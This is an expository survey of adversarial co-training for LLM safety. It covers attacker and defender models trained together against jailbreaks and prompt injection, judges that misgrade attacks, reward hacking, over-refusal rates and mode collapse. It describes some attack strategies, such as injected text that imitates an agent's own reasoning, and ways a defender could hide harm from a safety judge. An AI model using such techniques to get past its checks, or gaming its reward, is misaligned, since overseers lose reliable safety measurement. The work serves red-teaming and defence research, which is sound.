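Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about their game: at a Nash equilibrium, the defender's response to every possible prompt is safe. The proof assumes a judge that gives −1 to an unsafe response, 0 to a bare refusal and 0 or more to any other safe response. It then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt draws an unsafe response.
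2. The attacker could send that prompt every time and bring the average score down to −1.
3. At an equilibrium the attacker cannot gain by changing, so the average must already be −1.
4. The defender could then refuse everything and raise the average to at least 0.
5. The defender can therefore gain by changing, so this was not an equilibrium.

The PIN game has no such fallback, which is why its equilibrium leaves the attacker with a 40% success rate.

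Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. In the PIN game, alternating best responses never reach one. The theorem also defines safety by the judge's score, so if WildGuard mistakes a harmful response for a safe one, a defender can give that response at equilibrium.

Step 2 requires an attacker that can send any prompt, but Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites seed requests and is penalised during training for straying from the starting model. An appendix to the paper therefore limits the guarantee to a set of permitted attacker policies. The encoded poem in the PIN game is an example of an attack that such a set can leave out.

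The same appendix creates a problem for step 4. It restates the game to allow only defenders that don't refuse harmless requests. According to the appendix, the theorem still applies unchanged, but the proof depends on a defender that refuses everything, which the new rule excludes. A defender that refused only harmful requests would be allowed, but the proof would then have to assume that such a defender exists, which is much of what the theorem is meant to establish.

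Finally, the proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models usually sample their responses. With sampling, the proof constrains only the average score for each prompt. If the value of the game is 0, a prompt could still draw a harmful response (−1) 40% of the time and an excellent one (+1) 60% of the time, because its average score would be 0.2.

In practice, the defender's share of harmless responses settled near 100% during training, as measured against its own attacker and by its own judge. X-Teaming, a separate method that plans attacks over several messages, still succeeded 66% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter defender, down from 76% before training. The theorem is better read as a reason to try co-training than as a description of the trained model.

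Paulus and colleagues make a different equilibrium argument for AdvGame. In their idealised setting, the defender can choose its response to each prompt independently. Its best response to a given prompt therefore doesn't depend on which prompts the attacker usually sends, so changes in the attacker's policy don't make it cycle. The attacker has a single best policy against that defender, so the equilibrium is unique. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to resist one attack can change how it handles another. The argument shows that an equilibrium exists in the ideal case, but not how safe the defender is at that equilibrium.

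### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI's GPT-Red extends co-training to agents that browse, read email and write code. Both sides begin as models that already reason well. Wallace and colleagues describe each iteration in seven steps:

1. The training program draws an environment, consisting of a conversation, an initial set of files and one defender from a pool.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a tool call, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender post a secret key to a web address. It also tells the attacker what a real adversary might know, such as the user's last message.
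3. The attacker develops its attack by trying drafts on the defender, and submits a final version. The program discards the draft trials.
4. Automatic checks determine whether the attack and the environment are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender resumes work from there.
6. The program computes the rewards, checking whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender completed the user's task.
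7. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker and the defender, using the record of what each did and the reward it earned.

The rewards in step 6 are usually asymmetric. If an injected email confuses an agent into abandoning the user's request without doing what the attacker wanted, neither side earns a reward for success. This avoids the gibberish problem that Paulus and colleagues describe, because the attacker gets no reward for merely derailing the defender. It also gives the attacker little reason to look for injections that only stop an agent from working, unless disruption is the assigned goal. On simpler tasks like the PIN example, a program can check which side won, and the rewards are often symmetric.

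In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI switched to a pool of several defenders. An attacker that faces different defenders has to use its drafts to find each one's weaknesses.

The full GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a pool of OpenAI models up to and including GPT-5.5. Its training also included ordinary tasks to preserve skills such as following instructions. OpenAI says it used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. The released model therefore learned from GPT-Red's attacks but was not its opponent throughout GPT-Red's training. The next attacker would have to find any weakness that training GPT-5.6 introduced.

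### When the defender is too strong for the attacker

Co-training needs an attacker and a defender of roughly similar strength. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than inventing a strong one. Once nearly every attack fails, the attacker's groups of sampled attacks contain no successes to learn from. The defender also stops learning, because it earns nearly the same reward whatever it does.

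AdvGRPO trains the attacker first. When co-training begins, the attacker often wins. The defender then improves, and both sides' rewards fluctuate until they level off after about 500 steps.

Bullwinkel and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version with three random seeds, for 300 steps per run. The table gives the mean success rate of attacks on the finished defender and the standard deviation across seeds.

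| Version of AdvGRPO | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 4.9 ± 1.2% | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 1.9 ± 0.6% |
| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1 ± 1.5% | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 3.1 ± 2.2% |
| Rewards added before computing advantages | 5.9 ± 5.0% | 30.4 ± 14.9% | 27.3 ± 4.3% | 2.1 ± 1.4% |
| Models alternate every step | 6.0 ± 1.8% | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 1.9 ± 0.5% |

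Starting with an untrained attacker gave the worst mean on all four tests, but three runs per version are too few to measure the effect precisely. The difference from the full system is about 10 points on WildJailbreak, roughly one standard error, and 2.2 points on HarmBench, about two standard errors. The larger spread on WildJailbreak suggests that training the attacker first may mainly prevent occasional bad runs. The evidence for alternating every ten steps instead of every step is weak, since the results are almost identical on two of the tests.

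Co-training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker instead of a 7-billion-parameter one also reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on the finished defender from 31.7% to 21.2%, and of HarmBench attacks from 8.1% to 4.7%.

Other systems protect the attacker in different ways. *CoER* first trains the attacker to imitate successful attacks by two stronger models, including their failed attempts and later revisions. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) runs two training jobs for the attacker for every one for the defender, and skips the defender's job when fewer than four successful attacks are available to train on.

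### Evidence that both sides improve

When both sides are learning, the attacker's success rate is hard to interpret by itself, because it can fall when the defender improves or when the attacker gets worse. Wallace and colleagues tracked it in a controlled experiment on tasks like the PIN example. The attacker found a strategy, its success rate dipped as the defender learned to resist, and the attacker moved on to another strategy. Early on, the attacker made simple attempts to override the developer's message. Later it began writing text that imitated the defender's reasoning, so that the defender would mistake the attacker's instructions for its own thoughts.

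The cycle from the PIN game could also produce this pattern. To check, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of both models during training and matched attackers from different stages with defenders from different stages. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every defender, including the old ones. In a pure cycle, an attacker that had just switched to translation would do badly against an old defender that guarded against translation. The result is good evidence that this attacker accumulated skills instead of cycling, but it comes from one family of tasks and cannot reveal kinds of attack that no saved attacker tried.

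OpenAI compared defenders trained against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. On tests kept out of training, the defender trained against the third attacker improved fastest and was the most robust.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) uses a simpler check, testing each trained role against the original, untrained model. Both roles improved. On AdvBench, for example, training one Qwen defender cut the original attacker's success by 68.3%. This test measures progress from the starting point, but it can't show whether later versions have lost skills that earlier ones had, because the opponent never changes.

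An attacker's success rate can also rise while its attacks get worse. Over three rounds in *CHASE* (2026), the attacker's raw success rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76%, while the average rating of how convincing its successful attacks were fell from 4.79 out of 5 to 2.83 and then 2.38. The attacker got past the defender more often by giving up some of the original intent. The change from round to round shrank from 23 percentage points to 10, which *CHASE* treats as a sign that the game is converging. The same pattern could appear if the attacker were running out of new attacks.

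### Training only one side

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training each role alone. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept a high success rate, but partly by changing what the seed requests asked for. The share of its rewrites that preserved the original intent fell to about 60%. In a separate classification, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had trained against and were more likely to converge on a few strategies.

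A defender trained alone, on a fixed set of attacks, soon became almost perfectly harmless in training, but it did worse than the self-play defender on most outside tests. For Qwen2.5-14B the results were:

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
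| Defender only, with helpful examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with helpful examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

The first three columns give attack success rates. Conversation quality is how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary requests. Both kinds of safety training reduced it sharply, and adding examples of good ordinary answers restored it. But the examples also reduced self-play's advantage, raising attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2% and eliminating the advantage on DAN. Self-play still looks worthwhile for this model, despite the smaller benefit.

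### Rewards for harmless tasks

A defender can defeat every jailbreak by refusing every request. Suppose such a defender scores 1 on each attack and 0 on each harmless request, while a more discerning defender scores 0.9 on both. If training contains only attacks, refusing everything scores higher. If half the requests are harmless, refusing everything averages only 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the discerning defender. The discerning defender has the higher average when more than a tenth of the requests are harmless.

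All the main systems include some way to discourage unhelpful refusals. MART excludes a blunt refusal from the training data if it misses the helpfulness threshold, even if it passes the safety threshold. AdvGRPO mixes harmless requests into each of the defender's batches and rewards relevant, detailed answers to them. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* trains the defender to prefer the original model's answer to a harmless request over a refusal.

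A defender may answer easy harmless requests but still refuse anything that looks suspicious. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame therefore have the attacker disguise harmless requests as dangerous ones, and reward the attacker when the defender refuses them. The attacker then searches for over-refusal the same way it searches for jailbreaks.

For agents, the user's own task takes the place of a harmless request. GPT-Red's defenders have to finish that task even when an injection is present, so an agent that stops work at the first suspicious email loses its reward. *CoDeL* (2026) also trains its defender on copies of tasks that contain no injection.

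These rewards reduce over-refusal without eliminating it. AdvGRPO's defender originally answered 99.2% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests, which resemble harmful ones. It answered 95.6% after training against the smaller attacker and 88.8% after training against the larger one. The larger, stronger attacker thus made the defender harder to break but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. AdvGame reduced the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 98.8% to 69.9%, even though half of its game rewarded the right response to harmless requests.

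Liu and colleagues report an extreme case with latent adversarial training, a different kind of safety training that perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input. The training almost eliminated harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests the model answered on XSTest, a test for over-refusal, from 92.4% to 0.4%.

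## How attackers exploit a flawed reward

Reinforcement learning makes an attacker better at whatever earns reward. If the reward doesn't match what the designers want the attacker to find, the attacker gets better at the wrong thing while its success rate keeps rising. Researchers call this mismatch reward misspecification and exploiting it reward hacking.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied agents in four environments with deliberately flawed rewards. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one. In some cases, the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a certain capability level. A judge that works well with a weak attacker may therefore fail with a stronger one.

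### A worked example

Suppose an attacker writes emails meant to make an agent forward a confidential file. One kind of attack truly works 20% of the time, and the judge scores it correctly. Another kind makes the agent quote the request while declining it. This never works, but the judge mistakes the quotation for compliance 60% of the time. If x is the share of attacks that are of the useless kind, then:

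measured success = 0.2 × (1 − x) + 0.6 × x

true success = 0.2 × (1 − x)

| Share of useless attacks | Measured success | True success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% |

Training makes useless attacks more common. When useless and working attacks are equally common, the mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Under GRPO, useless attacks then get an average advantage of about 0.41 and working attacks about −0.41, so each update makes working attacks rarer. By the end of training, measured success has tripled, but true success has fallen to zero. A defender trained on these attacks would learn to stop quoting requests, which would not protect the file.

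The attacker shifts to useless attacks whenever the judge marks them as successful more often than real attacks succeed. If real attacks beat a strong defender only 1% of the time, a judge that wrongly passes 2% of useless ones is enough to cause this shift. Judges therefore have to become more accurate as defenders improve.

### How different judges err

A program that searches the defender's output applies its rule exactly, so its errors come from the rule. For example, a search for "1234" misses a PIN written in words. A program can instead check the state of the environment, such as whether the simulated outbox contains an email to the attacker's address. This check is harder to fool because it doesn't depend on how the agent describes its actions, but it still misses the same harm if the agent causes it in a way the program's author didn't foresee.

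Guo and colleagues ran each of their grading programs on sample responses that should pass and others that should fail, and kept only the tasks whose programs distinguished between the two. This removed almost all mismatches between task and program but did not guarantee that a program was fully correct, so they also reviewed the tasks by hand.

A trained classifier can grade jailbreaks, but its grades reflect the categories and examples it was trained on. A language model with a rubric is more flexible, because the designer can write new criteria for each goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) automates this step by having a large model write the rubrics, which a much smaller model or the target itself applies. Using the target as the judge needs no extra model, but a target that doesn't recognise a request as harmful may not recognise its own answer as harmful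 either.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, compared eight judges on identical responses. The responses came from two older Llama models under GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters found by automated search. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 responses by hand and counted 48 successes. Four of the judges made these errors:

| Judge | Real successes missed (of 48) | Failures counted as successes (of 992) |
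|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases (program) | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench (classifier) | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 35 | 45 |

OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, which accounts for 23 of its 35 misses. It also flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons, so an attacker trained on its verdicts could earn reward by making the defender refuse at length. The HarmBench classifier's misses included 14 responses to requests for misinformation such as fake news and fake reviews, so an attacker trained on it would earn little reward for eliciting such responses.

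Of the judges compared, GPT-4o with written criteria and a yes-or-no answer agreed most closely with the human labels. Its Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI Moderation's was 0.21. These figures depend on one person's labels, and Wan and colleagues ran Llama Guard without the list of hazards in its standard prompt, so the results are better evidence of how the judges differ than of which is best.

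A rubric's details can matter as much as the choice of model. When GPT-4o rated the same responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% if only 5s did. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation also depends heavily on the wording of its prompt and the underlying model.

### Judges under attack

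Developers usually validate a judge on ordinary responses, but attacks produce unusual ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four widely used safety judges on responses that attacks elicited from four open models, using 6,642 human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses.

That result overstates how often judges err in general, because people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But flagged responses are the ones that matter for a trained attacker, because the attacker is rewarded for them. People rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses as harmful, about 22%, even though they counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply but gave instructions that would not work.

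Making many attempts gives a judge more chances to err. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 as harmful, the chance that it flags at least one of 1,000 harmless responses is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times, benefits from these errors. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once each rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were truly harmful.

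The same study found no consistent increase in the harmfulness of responses as an attack's search went on. One of the attacks used a judge's score to guide its search. These attacks optimise individual prompts and don't train an attacker model, but training optimises against the judge in the same way, over far more attempts.

### Four gaps between the reward and the goal

An attack can earn reward without exposing a real weakness if the judge is wrong about harm, if the attack uses access that no adversary would have, or if it breaks the letter of a rule without causing harm. A reward that treats all successes alike can also draw the attacker away from the serious ones.

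A judge can mistake harmless output for a successful attack. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, a Llama model asked for fake news wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the best GPT-4o judge treated it as parody. An attacker trained with Llama Guard or OpenAI Moderation as its judge could therefore be rewarded for eliciting harmless jokes.

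An attacker model can gain access that would be impossible in a real attack because the training program controls the whole simulation. Someone who attacks through a web page can change the page's text, but not the format or function of the agent's search tool. Wallace and colleagues note that an attacker can cheat by editing parts of the defender's task that a realistic adversary could not reach, so they let GPT-Red change only a single tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and never the user's instruction file. Without such limits, the attacker could write its instruction where the defender expects the user's, and a success would show only that agents obey their users.

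When a program grades the attacks, attackers often meet the formal criterion for success without causing harm. In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the developer's message prohibited the defender from outputting emojis, symbols or pictograms. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checker counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often used ambiguous requests like this. Nasr and colleagues saw something similar when testing StruQ, a defence against injection. Their attacker could choose both the string that the defender had to output and the text around it, and it learned to repeat the string many times. Any language model is likely to echo a string repeated like this, so the attack's success doesn't measure how well the defence works.

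In jailbreaks, the attacker can supply the harmful content itself, for example by giving the defender a forbidden text to translate. The output is then harmful by most rubrics, but the user already had the information. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that during multi-turn training, AdvGRPO's attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of prompting the defender to answer it.

A reward of 1 for any success and 0 for a failure ignores how severe the harm is. Suppose one attack makes an agent reveal the title of a calendar entry half the time, and another makes it reveal a bank password 10% of the time. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, so training favours the calendar attack. If the designer instead sets the reward at 1 for a calendar title and 100 for a password, the averages become 0.5 and 10, and training favours the password attack. Choosing these weights takes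 judgement, and training will steer the attacker away from any harm that the designer underrates.

For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's rubric measures how close the defender's output comes to a maximally harmful answer. AdvGRPO's reward, a × (c + d) / 200, also varies with severity, but it adds the ratings for harm (c) and detail (d) before multiplying by relevance (a). A reply rated 10 for relevance, 0 for harm and 10 for detail therefore earns 0.5, the same as one rated 10, 10 and 0. The attacker can thus be rewarded for eliciting a detailed but harmless reply, though the judge may seldom give such a reply full marks for relevance to a harmful goal.

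### Defenders exploit rewards too

In co-training, the defender also learns from the judge, so it can be rewarded for hiding harm instead of avoiding it. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the defender's reward to zero if the goal is in English but more than 30% of the letters in the reply are non-Latin. Otherwise the defender might avoid a low score by switching languages. The rule takes little compute, but it would not catch a switch to Spanish, and it would penalise a correct answer to an English request for a Russian translation.

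A change of style alone can mislead a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that restyling the same outputs raised the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Altering outputs specifically to fool the judge led some judges to classify every harmful output as safe. If a defender were trained on such a judge's scores, training would reinforce any style that happened to hide harmful content.

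A safety classifier can also mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites earlier work in which models answered harmful requests with deceptive replies that sounded harmful and fooled safety classifiers. An attacker trained against such a model would earn reward for eliciting replies that give no real help with the harmful request.

Some researchers use "reward misspecification" for a flaw in the reward that made the defender safe in the first place. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, argue that jailbreaks work where safety training ended up favouring a harmful response over a harmless one. Developers rarely publish the reward they used, so the paper infers it from how training changed the model:

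r(y) = ln [p(y) / p₀(y)]

The reward r for a response y is ln(p(y)/p₀(y)), where p(y) is the trained model's probability of giving y to a prompt and p₀(y) is the original model's. The paper's measure, ReGap, is r for a harmless response minus r for a harmful one. If training made a refusal four times as likely and halved the probability of a harmful answer, ReGap is ln 4 − ln 0.5, or about 2.08. If an attacker adds text that leaves the trained model only 0.8 times as likely as the original to refuse and 1.6 times as likely to give the harmful answer, ReGap is ln 0.8 − ln 1.6, or about −0.69. A value near or below zero marks a prompt on which the safety training failed.

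Xie and colleagues tested ReGap on models with a planted backdoor, a piece of text that always triggers harmful behaviour. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts without the backdoor text and nearly 99% of prompts with it. They then trained a model to write text that lowers ReGap. A single attempt by this model succeeded 49% of the time against Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, but only 4.8% of the time against Llama 2 7B.

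The two meanings describe different rewards, but in co-training one error by the judge can distort both. If the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, training rewards the defender for giving that answer and leaves the attacker no incentive to expose it.

### Repairs and their costs

The most direct fix is a validity check that gives zero reward to attacks that should not count. GPT-Red's training uses programs, which can check an attack's length or format, and language models, which assess whether the attack obeys the rules. For jailbreaks, one filter rejects messages that already contain the forbidden content and ask only for a superficial change, and another rejects messages that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. Self-RedTeam's small bonus for faithful rewrites serves a similar purpose.

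A validity check is also a judge, and its errors affect what the attacker learns. When it rejects a legitimate attack, the attacker learns to avoid a real weakness. For example, the plausibility filter may teach the attacker to avoid strange text, although real adversaries can send it. Wallace and colleagues inspected their checks and describe them as highly effective, but do not report how often the checks err.

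*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* uses a much weaker validity check, which tests only whether a message is between 20 and 1,499 characters long and whether it opens with a stock refusal. This removes broken outputs but would not catch any of the tricks described above. The study used the HarmBench classifier both to train its attackers and to measure their progress. Success on the first attempt rose by between 58 and 81 percentage points in its three runs, so some of that rise could come from exploiting the classifier.

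AdvGRPO has a simple guard against attackers that answer the harmful goal themselves. If the attacker's message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, its reward for good writing drops to zero. This also penalises a genuine attack that includes code, and an attacker can avoid the penalty by answering in plain paragraphs. The guard doesn't change the larger reward, which is for the defender's reply, so an attacker that answers the goal could still earn that reward if it draws a harmful reply.

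Multiplying rubric scores stops an attack from offsetting a failure on one essential criterion with high scores on the others. If the defender gives a detailed, harmful reply to a different question, averaging ratings of 0, 10 and 10 would still give 6.7 out of 10, while AdvGRPO's formula gives 0. AdvGRPO scores the attacker's messages in a similar way, multiplying by faithfulness to the goal so that the attacker can't drift to easier goals. However, one mistaken zero for relevance erases the whole reward, even when the attack succeeded.

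Developers can also keep one judge out of training and use it only for testing. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains an attacker for conversations, used GPT-4o as the separate judge and found substantial agreement between automated and human scores. In the worked example, a separate judge that recognised quotations would have shown success falling to zero. But a separate judge reveals the problem only after training has gone wrong, and it misses the problem if it shares the first judge's weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often share weaknesses. On responses that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge was far less accurate than usual.

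Panels of judges have the same limitation. The study found cases where judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, and their averaged scores did not clearly match human ratings. Panels also take a lot of compute in training. RL-Hammer writes 64 attacks per training step, so a panel of five would need 320 verdicts per step.

### Re-judging apparent successes

A panel is more practical after an attack campaign, when it has to review only the apparent successes. Franco (2026) used a panel this way in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco used HackAgent, an open-source framework from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, to attack them with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers searched for prompts without updating their weights. One model scored responses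 during the attacks. Five newer models from different companies then reviewed every apparent success, and Franco counted a success only if at least four rated the response harmful.

The panel confirmed 3,217 of 6,840 apparent successes, or 47%. The share that survived varied widely:

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewriting after refusals) | 15.5% | 29.6% | – |
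| TAP (search through a tree of prompts) | 54.4% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| PAP (persuasion in a single message) | 55.2% | 54.1% | 71.8% |

By the panel's standard, about five in six of PAIR's apparent successes against Opus 4.8 were false. PAIR could rewrite its prompt up to 12 times in each of eight parallel streams and stopped once the scorer reported success. Each rewrite was another chance for a scoring error, and PAIR stopped even when the reported success was false, which may explain part of the high rate of false successes.

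The 93.8% for TAP against Fable 5.1 is not directly comparable with the other TAP results, because the attacker model also scored the responses in that campaign. A high survival rate can also mean that the first scorer was too strict. The panel reviewed only the responses that the scorer flagged, so it could remove false successes but not find successes the scorer had missed.

The panel's own members disagreed considerably. Four of them rated between 58% and 67% of the apparent successes harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash rated only 20% harmful. Requiring four votes out of five therefore usually meant that the other four had to agree. Franco kept every verdict and recalculated the success rates for TAP and PAP combined under each possible rule:

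| Model | 1 vote required | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | All 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on how strict the panel is. Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker than Fable 5.1 if one or two votes are enough, and much stronger if all five are required.

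No one has checked a large sample of the panel's verdicts by hand. In a small sample of unanimous verdicts against Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the responses opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing but then supplied the harmful content. A person or program that read only the opening would have wrongly concluded that the attack failed.

### Comparing success rates across studies

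Published attack success rates often measure different things under the same name. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Their experiment showed that the choice of judge can change which model appears more vulnerable. OpenAI Moderation gave success rates of 3.5% against Llama 2 and 7.7% against Llama 3, while the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%. Human labels showed little difference between the models, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

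In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same quantity and each measures it accurately. An earlier study reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for GCG, but the two rates measured different quantities. Its method generated 392 responses to each request and picked the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got only one response. To show how much repetition can raise the success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B unmodified harmful requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in another study had scored 88% against the same model, with a slightly different judge.

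Some requests in such tests are harmless. A set meant to break AI companies' usage policies included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on the rest shows that the model answers permitted questions.

For the second condition, they give a formula for the effect of judge error on a single attempt:

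expected measured rate = T × a + F × (1 − a)

Here a is the true success rate, T is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and F is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. If T is 76% and F is 16% for the first model, its measured success rate is 46%. If T is 90% and F is 30% for the second, its measured rate is 60%. The second model appears much less safe, although both are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both.

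With known error rates, a researcher can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (measured rate − F) / (T − F)

For the first model, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), or 50%. But T and F can vary with the model and the attack, so each combination needs its own sample of human labels. Labels collected before training soon become outdated. In the worked example, F rises from 0 to 60% as the attacker shifts to useless attacks, so a correction based on early samples would not account for the increase.

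False successes distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attacks truly succeed, and the grader recognizes 90% of real successes (T) but also counts 5% of failures as successes (F). The measured rate is then about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the apparent successes are false. When Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written attacks from the public competition against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, which inspection showed to be a grading error.

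## Why trained attackers settle on a few kinds of attack

An attacker can settle on one kind of attack even when its judge never makes a mistake. Suppose fictional framing gets harmful answers from a defender 60% of the time, and asking for a translation gets them 50% of the time. If an attacker uses fiction for a share x of its attacks, its expected success rate is 0.6x + 0.5(1 − x), or 0.5 + 0.1x. This is highest when x is 1, so the best attacker by this measure never asks for a translation. The developer would want to know about both weaknesses, but the attacker gets no extra reward for finding the second one. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

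An early example comes from *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023), which normally rewarded its attackers for varied prompts as well as successful ones. Without the reward for variety, the attackers settled on a very narrow set of prompts. One attacker, trained to draw toxic text from the older model GPT-2-xl, wrote prompts that just repeated "would you".

### What a drift penalty does

With a drift penalty, the objective becomes expected success minus β times the KL divergence, as *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) writes it. The attacker that maximises this objective gives each attack a the probability

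p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β) / Z

Here p₀(a) is the attack's starting probability, r(a) is its expected reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shifting a little probability from translation to fiction gains reward in proportion to the 0.1 difference in their expected rewards, but it also increases the penalty. The two effects cancel at the probabilities the formula gives, where the log odds of fiction over translation are 0.1 / β above their starting value.

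With β at 0.005, the logarithm of the odds rises by 20, which multiplies the odds by e^20, or about 485 million. An attacker that started by using both techniques equally often would end up writing about 485 million attacks that use fiction for every one that uses translation.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and presents it as a guarantee against mode collapse, because any attack that starts with a probability above zero stays above zero. At odds of 485 million to one, this guarantee has no practical value, since a run of 100,000 attacks would almost certainly contain no translations.

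A larger β would keep the odds closer to where they started, but it can't correct a bias in the starting model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula leaves the odds between two equally rewarded outputs unchanged. If two techniques work equally well but the starting model writes one ten times as often, the optimal model will too, for any β.

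The figure of 485 million assumes that every attack of a given kind has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 60% of the fictional attacks and 50% of the translations always work, and the rest never do. The formula applies to individual attacks, so it would raise the probability of every working attack by the same factor, and the odds of fiction to translation would rise only from 1:1 to 1.2:1. Real attackers probably fall between these extremes. They can learn to write better translations, but whether a particular attack works also depends on chance, because the defender samples its replies. If an attacker can make several techniques almost perfectly reliable, the formula gives it little reason to abandon any of them.

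### Where GRPO departs from the formula

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is about 0.49 in this example. A reward difference of 0.1 therefore counts as about 0.2, which by itself would raise the exponent from 20 to about 41.

GRPO's penalty, however, pushes the other way when β is small. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain that the usual implementation leaves out part of the penalty's gradient: it ignores how an update changes which outputs the model will sample. Training therefore does not optimise the intended objective. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where it leads instead. For large groups, and ignoring clipping, the attacker settles at

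p(a) = p₀(a) / (1 − A(a) / β)

where A(a) is the attack's average advantage, given the mix of attacks the attacker has settled on. The table applies both formulas to the example, assuming that the attacker starts with equal shares of fiction and translation. The first column of odds uses undivided rewards.

| Penalty weight β | Odds of fiction to translation, exponential formula | Odds under GRPO |
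|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 0.04 | 12 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
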